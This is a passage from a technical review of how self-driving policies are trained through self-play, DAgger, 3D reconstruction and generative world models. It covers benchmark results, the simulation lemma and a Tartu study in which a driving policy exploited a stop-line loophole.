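2. *The student.* A camera-based network drives all the vehicles in Gigapixel, badly at first. Whenever it reaches a new situation, the program copies the simulation and lets the teacher drive on from there for a short time. The path that the teacher takes becomes the right answer for the student.
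3. *The move to real images.* Rowe and colleagues pair real photographs from a car with Gigapixel's drawings of the same moments. They freeze the part of the student that plans, and retrain the part that sees until a photograph produces the same internal signals and the same plan as the drawing.

The second step is DAgger, the method from Ross and colleagues described earlier. In the simulator, the half-trained student's mistakes hurt nobody, and the expert is a program that can label actions for as long as training requires. In a comparison with a smaller camera-based network, DAgger reached a moderate driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play reinforcement learning from images.

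Rowe and colleagues tested the results in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that reconstructs real streets and has four levels of difficulty. They compared two network designs, one that proposes a single path and one that scores 64 candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score.

| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, imitation | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
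| Single path, Gigapixel | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| Scored paths, imitation | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Scored paths, imitation with added recovery data | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Scored paths, Gigapixel | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

The Gigapixel policies have the higher average in both designs, but nearly all of the gain comes from the medium level. Their lead over imitation with added recovery data, which gives the network practice at correcting mistakes, is only 0.4 points. Even the best policy completed only about half of its routes in these scenes on average.

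At the extreme level, where other cars try to cause collisions, the imitation policy with scored paths clearly beats its Gigapixel counterpart. Rowe and colleagues watched the recordings and concluded that the imitation policy drives fast enough to escape the attackers, while the Gigapixel policy gives way and gets stuck. Over the whole test, the imitation policy's average collision speed was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the Gigapixel policy. This suggests that the score undervalues caution, though a car that gets stuck has also failed.

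The researchers also retrained the single-path design in Gigapixel to compare training methods. With plain behaviour cloning it averaged 18.6. DAgger with one learning car among recorded traffic raised that to 30.1, and letting the student drive every vehicle raised it to 33.2. Most of the improvement came from correcting the student on its own mistakes, and the rest came from self-play among students. The teacher's skill came from self-play in every version.

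### What the teacher can see and the camera cannot

The teacher may brake for a cyclist hidden behind a lorry because it has information about the cyclist. The student can detect only the lorry, but it is trained to brake too. Rowe and colleagues list this as a limitation. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) treat it as a reason to do without the teacher.

Pictura, from the French car-parts maker Valeo, also builds on PufferDrive. It draws simple shapes at low resolution, with four cameras of 96 by 54 pixels for each driver, which lets it run up to 500,000 driver steps a second on a newer GPU. That is fast enough for PPO to learn directly from images. The resulting policy, Alberti, trained for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million kilometres, and saw its surroundings only through the simulated cameras.

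Yin and colleagues let Alberti and a policy with full information about the scene take over the same car, hundreds of times, as it approached a blind corner. Alberti slowed down whether or not a car was hidden around the corner. The other policy sped up when the road there was empty, because it had that information. A camera-based student trained to copy that decision would learn to accelerate into blind corners even though its cameras couldn't show whether the road ahead was empty.

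On the maps where it trained, in the usual traffic density, Alberti collided and ran red lights more often than a similar policy that received exact data instead of a limited view. Its rate of red-light violations was 0.058, compared with 0.009 for the other policy. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. On layouts from Waymo's recordings, Alberti reached 86% of its goals, while the other policy reached 72%. However, those layouts had no traffic lights, and Pictura drew them in the same simple shapes that Alberti had trained on. The researchers have not yet tested Alberti on real camera images.

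### Harder scenes and new cities

Self-play generates difficult encounters, but not obstacles such as broken-down lorries or traffic cones. To add them, TerraZero uses a program that fills real road layouts with construction zones, crashed vehicles, parked cars and pedestrians who cross anywhere, in a different mix each time. The policy learns from scratch, without human examples.

TerraZero scored 94.19 on nuPlan, barely ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. Its lead was wider on InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. It scored 70.87 there, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which was rule-based. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that InterPlan's situations resemble those the policy had practised. The result is good evidence that practising rare hazards helps with those hazards, but weaker evidence that it helps with hazards the designers did not think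 of.

A car may also have to drive in a city where its developers have no recordings. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by imitation in Boston and moved it to a simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its goal in only 42% of scenes. Their method, NOMAD, builds a simulator from the new city's map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and trains the policy there by self-play. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training they picked. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, as the share of scenes in which a car left the road and failed to reach its goal fell from 36.0% to 0.9%.

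NOMAD encourages human-like driving by subtracting a penalty from PPO's training objective. The penalty grows as the policy assigns less probability to actions that were likely under the Boston policy. When Wang and colleagues removed both the penalty and the Boston starting point, the cars reached nearly all their goals but moved less like human drivers. This matters on a real street, where other people have to predict what the car will do.

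The two papers seem to disagree about whether a policy needs to practise in the city where it will drive. Wang and colleagues found that extra self-play in Boston helped much less in Singapore than self-play on Singapore's own map. TerraZero's policy, trained only on American cities, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. This may be because TerraZero varies its training world far more, but the groups also measured different things, and a car that moves realistically for eight seconds can still miss its turning.

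### From the simulator towards the road

These results all come from simulators and benchmarks, and none of the experiments put a self-play policy in control of a real vehicle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such policies to it. Wu and colleagues leave that transfer to future work, and add that varying the simulated controls does not fully make up for missing physics such as tyre grip. Wang and colleagues say their results are not "a claim of deployment readiness".

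Self-play also helps train SuperDrive, PlusAI's system for driving trucks on real roads. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the company extended earlier research on cars in city streets to motorways and heavy goods vehicles, where speeds differ more and a driver has to prepare for an exit much earlier. It deliberately makes the traffic difficult, for example by telling 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. SuperDrive learns from the resulting merges, cut-ins and near misses, and from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving.

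PlusAI describes self-play as a source of practice traffic and examples, and does not say that a policy trained by self-play alone drives its trucks. It also says that SuperDrive's safety "is now moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash rates or road-test results to support this.

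## Can a simulator reproduce what the car's sensors would see?

Simulators can now produce camera images good enough to train a driving network when the simulated car stays close to a route that a real car has recorded. The further the simulated car strays from that route, the more of the image the simulator has to generate without recorded data. There is little public evidence that these images are accurate for events that no car has recorded. This matters most for end-to-end systems, which learn from camera images.

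Developers build simulators with realistic sensors in four main ways.

| Method | Source of the images | What engineers can vary | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built scenes | 3D models drawn by a game engine | Almost anything, including weather, sensors and traffic | People have to build and script each scene, and the images look artificial |
| Replay | Recorded sensor data | Very little | The images exist only for the route the recording car took |
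| 3D reconstruction | A 3D model computed from a recorded drive | The car's path and the positions of other road users | Image quality falls away from the recorded route |
| Generative world model | A neural network trained on large amounts of video | The car's actions, the road layout, the weather, and objects nobody recorded | A convincing image may still be wrong |

### Scenes built by hand

CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) is a widely used simulator of the first kind. It includes its own streets, buildings and vehicles, and researchers choose the sensors and the weather. A game engine can draw the scene from any position, so a car that leaves its lane still gets a correct view. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used one of CARLA's two towns at the time for training and the other, which looked different, for testing.

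*CARJAN* (2025) describes writing CARLA scenarios as "code-intensive and error-prone", and especially cumbersome for subtle encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. Simulated images are also a problem for end-to-end systems, because a network trained on computer-game graphics may perform poorly on photographs.

### Why replay fails when the car leaves the recording

Recorded images are real, but the recorded traffic does not react to the learner, as in the open-loop tests described earlier. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) deliberately assumes that the surroundings do not react to the car, which simplifies training because the program has to calculate only how the learner's own car moves.

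The camera view is wrong too. If the recording car drove at 50 km/h and the learner chooses 40, then after about a second and a half the learner is 4 metres behind the place where the camera took the pictures.

The American company comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, spent years working around the problem with the camera view. Its program estimated the distance to each point in an image, moved the points to where they would appear from the new position, and filled in the gaps. According to the company's blog post on the method, reflections and night lighting came out wrong, and engineers typically kept the new position less than 4 metres from the original to limit visible errors.

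Some of those errors depended on how far the car had moved from the recorded path. The driving network learned to use these errors as clues to the right action, but the clues would not exist on a real road. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the simulator could also represent only small changes in speed, so networks trained in it did not reliably choose a sensible speed on the motorway.

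### Traffic that reacts

To make the other vehicles react, engineers have to replace the vehicles' recorded paths with a model of a driver. The simplest model is a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. A vehicle controlled this way follows others sensibly, but it doesn't hesitate or force its way in.

*World Engine*, the study of reinforcement learning on rare hazards described earlier, adds a learned model of traffic. The model starts with random paths for all the surrounding vehicles and refines them together, step by step, into plausible traffic that responds to the learner. Different random starts produce cooperative, aggressive or hesitant drivers. Engineers can also give one vehicle a destination that makes it cut in, or steer the whole scene towards a near miss. A single recorded scene can yield hundreds of variations this way.

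The study tested this on 288 rare, difficult scenes of four seconds each. A planner trained by imitation got through 73.7% of them without colliding or leaving the road. Reinforcement learning without the learned traffic model raised this to 78.0%, and adding the model raised it to 88.9%. But adding the model also lowered the score for progress along the route from 56.7 to 47.7, so some of the extra safety may have come from driving more slowly.

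### Rebuilding a recorded street in 3D

The main method of reconstruction, *3D Gaussian splatting*, represents a street as a huge number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from them match the recorded photographs. It can then draw the street from camera positions the recording car never occupied, fast enough for the learner to drive in the reconstruction. Each moving vehicle has its own set of blobs, so engineers can move or remove it.

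*HUGSIM* (2024), the simulator in which Rowe and colleagues tested their Gigapixel policies, works this way. It has more than 400 scenarios built from over 70 recorded sequences. Its designers had to handle views beyond the recorded route and the far sides of vehicles that the recording car had seen from only one angle.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used splatting for training as well as testing. They collected 2,000 hours of human driving, picked 4,305 clips of dense and risky traffic, and rebuilt each one in 3D. They trained on 3,968 of these scenes and kept the other 337 for testing.

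The network first learned to recognise roads and vehicles, then to imitate human drivers. In the final stage, it alternated between the two methods, with four training steps of trial and error, using PPO, for every one of further imitation. It lost reward for hitting a moving or fixed obstacle, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far away from that path's direction. Any of these ended the attempt, because the simulated images usually deteriorate afterwards.

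| Final stage of training | Collision ratio | Approximate number of the 337 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 77 |
| Trial and error only | 0.143 | 48 |
| Both, at four to one | 0.089 | 30 |

The table shows that trial and error reduced collisions about 2.6-fold. This is a better measure of its effect than the paper's headline figure of threefold, which compares RAD with the best of three other imitation planners, which scored 0.270.

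The other vehicles in RAD follow their recorded paths in both training and testing, so they never react to the car being trained. This could teach the car a bad habit, because one of RAD's training rules favours speeding up when a collision threatens from behind. That makes sense if the vehicle behind cannot brake, but on a real road its driver usually would. The results show that trial and error helps in reconstructed scenes, but road tests would be needed to show whether what the car learns also works on real roads.

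The group's next system, *RAD-2*, trains without generating images. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) shift and rotate the overhead map of features that the network computes from recorded images, so that it matches the simulated car's position. They report 56% fewer collisions than strong imitation planners, and passengers in a real car found the driving safer and smoother. The features still come from a recording, so the method does not make the surrounding traffic react to the simulated car.

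*World Engine* combined reconstruction with reactive traffic to train Huawei's production driver-assistance system. The 45.5% reduction in collisions reported earlier was for vehicles cutting in, tested on 643 rare scenes. In rare scenes, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1%, and those with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%. The gain may have been smaller for pedestrians and cyclists because they are among the road users that the traffic model reproduces least well. In the short road test described earlier, the system needed one takeover before retraining and none after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

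Reconstruction can't supply an event that never appeared in a recording. *World Engine* acknowledges this limit and reports that its images develop visible faults when the car moves far from the original path.

### Generating the scene

A generative world model does not need a fixed 3D scene. Each image it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up over a long drive.

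*GAIA-2* (2025), from the British self-driving company Wayve, describes such a model that lets engineers set the car's speed and steering, the weather, the time of day, and whether the road is in Britain, Germany or the United States. They can also specify lanes, crossings and traffic lights, and position other road users.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments and learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of its cars' cameras and of their lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can control the result in three ways:

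- *Driving actions* change what the car does. Engineers can take an encounter where the car gave way and find out whether it could safely have gone first.
- *Scene layout* covers the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- *Text prompts* change the weather or the time of day, or create an entire scene.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

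Waymo argues that most simulators learn only from their company's own driving, whereas Genie 3 learned from videos that cover far more of the world. This lets the model generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road. The company also says the model stays realistic on new routes where splatting breaks down.

Waymo supported these claims with videos and interactive 3D views, but its announcement contains no error rates or measured comparison between generated and real sensor data. The company says in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", but gives no figures. It also points to its record over 127 million miles without a human driver, with about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That record is strong evidence that Waymo's development process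 as a whole works, but it can't show whether the sensor data generated for a tornado matches what a real one would produce.

### What companies have disclosed about training

Developers can use the same world model to train a policy or to test one. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* points out that the difference lies in how they use the model, not in its architecture. Impressive videos from a world model therefore reveal little about how a company trains its cars.

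Comma.ai has disclosed the most about its method. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which led to a driving network trained entirely in a learned simulator, or world model. The company released that network to customers in 2026 as part of openpilot 0.11. The world model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving video. A much smaller driving network then practises in video that the world model generates, while the training program disturbs the steering, speed and observations.

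The world model also produces the path the car should take. It receives images from later in the recorded drive, which show where the car should end up, so it can generate a route back after a mistake. The driving network learns to copy that route. This is closed-loop imitation, close to DAgger with the world model as the expert, and it uses no rewards.

Comma.ai reports that the new network chooses motorway speeds more reliably and that customers use its end-to-end speed control more than before. These results suggest a more useful product, but they do not measure crashes, and openpilot's users have to supervise it. The simulator is also slow. One GPU generates 12.2 frames a second, and each second of driving takes five frames, so the GPU produces about 2.4 seconds of driving each second. That is thousands of times fewer steps than Gigapixel produces.

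NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, an open-source reinforcement learning system in which an end-to-end network drives through simulated scenes among vehicles that react to it. Developers can substitute their own rewards and driving networks. The announcement explains how to train with AlpaGym but gives no training results.

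The other companies have published less about training:

- *Wayve.* In Wayve's announcement of GAIA-2, chief scientist Jamie Shotton said the company wanted to create "test and training environments". The company presented the larger GAIA-3, launched that December, as a tool to evaluate and validate its driving AI.
- *Tesla.* Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, discussed its simulator in an October 2025 talk. A summary shared by Sawyer Merritt says that the simulator generates eight camera feeds at once and that Tesla uses it for testing, training and reinforcement learning. This is second-hand, and the summary gives no measurements.
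- *Waabi.* The Canadian company Waabi (2022) said that its simulator, Waabi World, teaches its driving system to learn from its mistakes. Its main disclosure since then concerns how accurately the simulator predicts real driving.

### Checking an event that nobody recorded

Developers train world models mostly on recordings of careful drivers, who rarely crash, and *ReSim* (2025) finds that such models tend to generate safe outcomes even for dangerous actions. This is especially harmful to trial-and-error learning, because a learner that steers towards a parked car gets no penalty if the generated road stays clear, and so has no reason to stop. *ReSim* therefore adds examples of hazardous driving from a conventional simulator, since nobody can safely collect a wide range of them on real roads.

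A basic test of generated video checks whether it follows the car's commands. Comma.ai orders a change in position or speed, then uses a separate network to measure how far the camera appears to have moved. This works even for an invented scene, because engineers know what movement they asked for. The test does not check whether the other vehicles behave plausibly.

NVIDIA tested whether OmniDreams, a world model it introduced in June 2026, generates video with vehicles and lane markings where the simulator specified. The company generated video for 1,000 clips held back from training and ran standard detection software on it. The lane detector scored 0.828 out of 1, and the vehicle detector scored 0.400 on a stricter measure. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't include scores for the same detectors on real footage, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the generated images.

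NVIDIA also tested whether a developer would reach the same conclusions in OmniDreams as in a reconstruction-based simulator. It ran four driving systems through 501 scenes in both, and they ranked in the same order. Three of the four were versions of one system with four cameras, two cameras and one camera, so much of the order was predictable. The comparison also judged OmniDreams against another simulator rather than the real world. Reconstruction is a good stand-in for the world near a recorded path, but not for invented events, which have no recorded path.

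Waabi's test compares simulation directly with reality. In Urtasun (2025), *Simulator realism*, the company's founder, Raquel Urtasun, explains the procedure. Waabi drives a real vehicle through a situation, recreates the situation in the simulator, and lets the same version of the driving software handle it again. It then measures the distance between the real and simulated paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

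Waabi World scored 99.7%. Urtasun argues that simulated runs must be paired with real ones because overall statistics can match by accident. For example, a simulated vehicle might brake hard as often as a real one, but brake for imaginary pedestrians in a crowd when the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on the motorway.

The paired test is the most informative of these checks because it measures the combined effect of all the simulator's errors on driving. Its score is harder to interpret, because Urtasun's article does not specify what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance driven, an error of 0.3% over 500 metres would be 1.5 metres, enough to put a lorry partly in the next lane if the error were sideways. The published examples are also fairly routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and letting others merge. A high score on those is limited evidence that the simulator would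 be accurate for a crash or a tornado, and Waabi cannot run the paired test on an event until it has happened to a real vehicle.

Two safety researchers raised concerns with Axios about relying on simulated data. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models will lead to deaths. Her criticism applies most strongly to a company that relies on generated scenes alone. Waymo and Waabi also drive on real roads, where some of a simulator's mistakes will show up, but those drives are least likely to include the rarest events.

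Real footage can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Other people's dashcams have recorded floods, fires and animals on the road that a company's own cars have never encountered, and a simulation built from such a video at least starts from a real event. But if the simulated car acts differently from the car that recorded the video, the model still has to predict what follows.

Another approach uses a real vehicle and simulates only the hazard. Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes inserting simulated road users into a moving vehicle's sensor data within a few milliseconds. The vehicle physically brakes or swerves, with no real person in its path. The test can expose errors in the simulated physics of the vehicle, but the pedestrian's appearance and movement still come from the simulator.

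## What goes wrong when the simulator differs from the road?

A policy usually drives worse on a real road than it did in simulation, a difference engineers call the *sim-to-real gap*. A simulator can be wrong about what the car perceives, how the vehicle responds to commands, what other road users do, and what the rules of the road require. Training widens the gap, because a program that searches for reward also finds places where the simulator gives reward that the real world would not. Developers have reasonable remedies for errors in perception and vehicle response, but these do not fix a badly written rule.

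### Four kinds of error

PilotNet, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA, shows how faulty images can mislead a policy. To train the network to recover from a drift, the engineers shifted and rotated recorded pictures as if the world were flat. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that this distorted upright objects such as utility poles, and that the distortion carried information about the size of the shift. A network can learn to steer by this distortion instead of the road, but the distortion is absent in real driving. Goff and colleagues found comma.ai's network using the same kind of clue. To address the problem, NVIDIA recorded with several cameras mounted side by side and picked one at random for each example, so that the same drift did not always produce the same distortion.

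Errors in vehicle dynamics can be just as large. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, moved a policy from the CARLA simulator to a Ford van. The simulated car has 2.875 metres between its axles and can turn its front wheels by up to 70 degrees, while the van has 3.67 metres and 38.5 degrees. Under the paper's simple steering geometry, a command of about 12% of full lock takes the simulated car round a curve with a radius of 20 metres, but the van round one with a radius of about 47 metres. At a junction, the wider turn would put the van in the wrong lane or on the pavement.

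Other road users are harder to model than a van. In self-play, most copies of the policy lose points in a collision, so a car can pull out of a side road and rely on the others to brake. A real driver may not brake, because they are looking at a phone or expect to have priority.

Traffic rules cause trouble because designers have to turn each one into a calculation. The law forbids driving through a junction on red, but a simulator may subtract points only when a car touches a particular line on the map, so a car that drives around the line loses nothing. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward or escaping a penalty in a way the designers did not intend. A policy trained in Estonia did this, as described below.

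### How a small error adds up

A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. Let V be the policy's true value, meaning its expected discounted return in the world, and let V̂ be its value in the simulator. If both use the same rewards, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε (epsilon) is the simulator's largest single-step error, measured in *total variation*. This means that, for every situation and action, the probability the simulator assigns to any next event, such as the car ahead braking, is within ε of the true probability.

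The formula adds up the reward that could be lost at each step. In a single step, the simulator misplaces at most ε of the probability. At worst, the car loses all the reward it could still have collected, which is 1/(1 − γ), multiplied by γ because that reward starts one step later. Multiplying by ε gives a loss of at most γε/(1 − γ). The simulator can make the same error at every later step, and summing the discounted losses over all steps multiplies the result by another 1/(1 − γ).

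With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an error of 0.1% per step can shift the estimate by nearly 10% of that maximum.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the true maximum is slightly lower, about 9.0 in this case, because probability already assigned to the wrong state cannot be misassigned again. Their worst case has only two states and translates easily to driving. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step until it crashes and nothing afterwards. In the simulator it never crashes, so its value is 100. On the road it crashes with a probability of 0.001 per step, and its value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. At ten steps a second, that car crashes every 100 seconds on average, which makes it unusable even though the simulator's error in each step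 is only 0.001.

The error also grows as the policy looks further ahead. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it rises with the square of the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the policy. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the bound is 0.09 on a scale of 10, or less than 1%. With γ = 0.999, the value Gigaflow uses, the bound is 999 on a scale of 1,000, which rules out almost nothing. Even Lobel and Parr's tighter version allows an error of 500.

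These are worst cases, in which the simulator is wrong everywhere by the full ε. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) weights the error in each situation by how often the policy gets into it. A simulator can therefore be very inaccurate on mountain tracks and still give accurate results for a policy that stays in the city. But the survey adds a second source of error for simulators fitted to recorded driving. This error grows as the new policy departs from the recorded driving. Reinforcement learning changes the policy on purpose, so it tends to increase this error.

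### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The lemma concerns a single fixed policy, but training compares a huge number of policies and keeps those that score best. Suppose there are 100 ways to cross a junction, each truly worth 50 points, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will average about 57.5, and the extra 7.5 points are entirely error. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in cars that plan with a learned model of the world. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates.

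Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing a policy in simulation can be twice the simulator's error. The simulated score may be up to 9 points too low for the best policy and up to 9 points too high for a worse one, so the policy that scores highest in simulation can be up to 18 points worse on the road than the best one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for a large enough range of policies, any simulator that does not rank them exactly by their real-world performance will rank a worse policy above a better one somewhere, even among policies close to the best. The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of situations and actions, and many of these reversals may be too small to matter.

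The paper therefore also works out when large reversals are impossible. Call a reversal serious if the simulator prefers one policy by more than m points while the world prefers the other by more than m. With rewards between 0 and 1, no serious reversal can occur if the effective horizon is shorter than

√(m/ε)

For m = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 32 steps, or three seconds at ten steps a second. Many merges take longer. A developer who wants the policy to plan further ahead has to build a more accurate simulator or accept larger reversals.

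Data from the manoeuvres that the model overrates would correct it, but Qu and colleagues point out that in driving, collecting such data mostly means failing. They therefore let half-trained driving programs fail in a simulator, where an expert program labels each moment with what the driver should have done. This helped their planner in CARLA and in a second simulator, MetaDrive. The method makes a learned model match the simulator that supplied the failures more closely, but it doesn't reduce any difference between that simulator and the road.

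### Self-play on the map of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe such failures frankly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They work at the University of Tartu in Estonia and want to put a self-play policy in a real car there. They trained in a modified version of PufferDrive on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, using randomised rewards modelled on Gigaflow's. Each episode put 32 vehicles, from bicycle-sized to bus-sized, in an area 200 metres square with parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

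The first policies took sharp bends faster than any real car could. The fastest a car can take a flat bend is √(μgr), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius of the bend. With a radius of 20 metres and μ = 1, this is 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. Sisask and colleagues added a friction limit to the simulator, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide.

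They then tested two finished policies in CARLA, which has different roads, vehicle physics and scoring. One policy used a simple network called Deep Sets and the other a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Moving a policy between simulators is an easy way to test how it might transfer to the road, because it exposes behaviour that depends on one simulator's quirks. The table gives the results on the test routes of CARLA Leaderboard 1.0. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with an infraction factor, which is 1 for a faultless drive and falls with each infraction.

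| Policy | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.60 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.41 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.95 |

On two other sets of CARLA routes, the Tartu policies scored between 17 and 27, while Gigaflow scored 92 and 99. The comparison is uneven because Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and used a much larger network. The Transformer had also practised for only 57 simulated years, compared with 630 for Deep Sets, because it ran more slowly on the same hardware.

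Sisask and colleagues report that the Transformer's car left the planned route in 45% of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, and got stuck in 17%. In some cases it got stuck while overtaking, when it and an oncoming car both braked and then stood facing each other. The Transformer also broke many traffic rules. Crashes do not explain its low score, since it hit 15 vehicles and one pedestrian across all three sets of routes, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

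### Red lights and stop signs

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer and 117 stop-sign violations.

| Violation | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 84% | The car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red |
| Red light | 16% | The car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane |
| Stop sign | 62% | The car did not stop, but had no other vehicle to wait for |
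| Stop sign | 24% | The car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign |
| Stop sign | 14% | The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation |

The large group of red-light violations comes from a difference in how the two simulators score red lights. In the Tartu simulator, a car loses points if any part of it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. The researchers trained the policy under the first rule and tested it under the second. Real traffic law may differ from both.

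The other 16%, about 18 cases, are reward hacking. The stop line on the map spans only the lanes that enter the junction, so a car could swing into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and run the light without a penalty. In real traffic this would be far more dangerous than just running the light. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would close this loophole. They also note, without explaining why, that Gigaflow seems to have used nearly the same rule and yet ran very few red lights, so reading a reward function is evidently not enough to predict which loopholes a policy will exploit.

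Most of the stop-sign violations follow from the researchers' decision not to penalize cars for crossing the lines that represent stop signs on their map. The map uses the same kind of line for give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers hoped that cars would learn to give way from the danger of collision alone. The policy did learn to stop for other vehicles most of the time, but 14% of cases, about 16, were dangerous, and these are the most worrying.

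### Traffic that is too polite

The researchers also built test scenes on the map of Tartu, with copies of the policy driving the cars. In 63 of them, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to negotiate with each other and, as far as these tests show, ignored the line.

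That works when both drivers are copies of one policy, but a human driver on the main road will expect the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues say that relying on other vehicles to cooperate is probably one cause of their low scores.

Pedestrians in the training simulator never reacted to cars, so the policy had to learn to steer around them. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian walking over a crossing, the car stopped for the pedestrian in only 14%. In 71% it drove over the crossing behind the pedestrian, and in 15% it passed in front. The car stopped in 39% of scenes where the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb. A real pedestrian might step back in alarm, into the path of a car about to pass close behind.

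Some sensible behaviour did emerge without a specific reward. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. Sisask and colleagues still consider the policy unready for the road. It assumes perfect knowledge of every nearby object. They plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training, and suggest adding human driving data for behaviour that is hard to write as a reward, such as giving way properly.

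### Varying the simulator

*Domain randomisation* means randomly varying uncertain features of the simulator during training, so that the policy learns to drive under all the variations. If the real car falls within the range of these variations, the policy should be able to handle it too.

The Tartu simulator gives each vehicle a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 and multiplies every steering and acceleration command by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. A vehicle's policy does not receive these numbers, so it cannot use them to predict how the car will respond. Gigaflow varied its vehicles in a similar way but gave each driver the values for its own vehicle. Without the hidden factors, the Tartu policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

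Engineers can apply the same idea to sensors by adding noise, blur or missed detections. Goff and colleagues at Comma.ai randomise the vehicle by simulating steering delays, wind and differences in how cars respond. Their world model generates images from the car's position rather than from its steering commands, so they can change the simulated vehicle without retraining the image generator. Customers' use of openpilot is good evidence that the method works on real cars, at least with a person supervising.

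Randomisation covers only the properties that designers choose to vary, within the ranges they set. The coefficient of friction on ice can be as low as about 0.1, far below the Tartu range. At that value, a car can take the same 20-metre bend at no more than about 16 km/h. Designers could extend the range that far, but a policy that cannot tell ice from tarmac would then have to take every bend very slowly or risk sliding. Varying the friction also does not fix the stop line that cars can drive around, because every variation contains the same loophole.

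### Adapting only the perception

If a policy already plans well in simulation, developers can keep its planning and change only how it processes images. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes a network that learned to translate between simulated and real images while learning to steer from simulated examples. On a real road, the car followed its lane for 3 kilometres between human interventions. This was impressive for 2018, although the task was only lane following.

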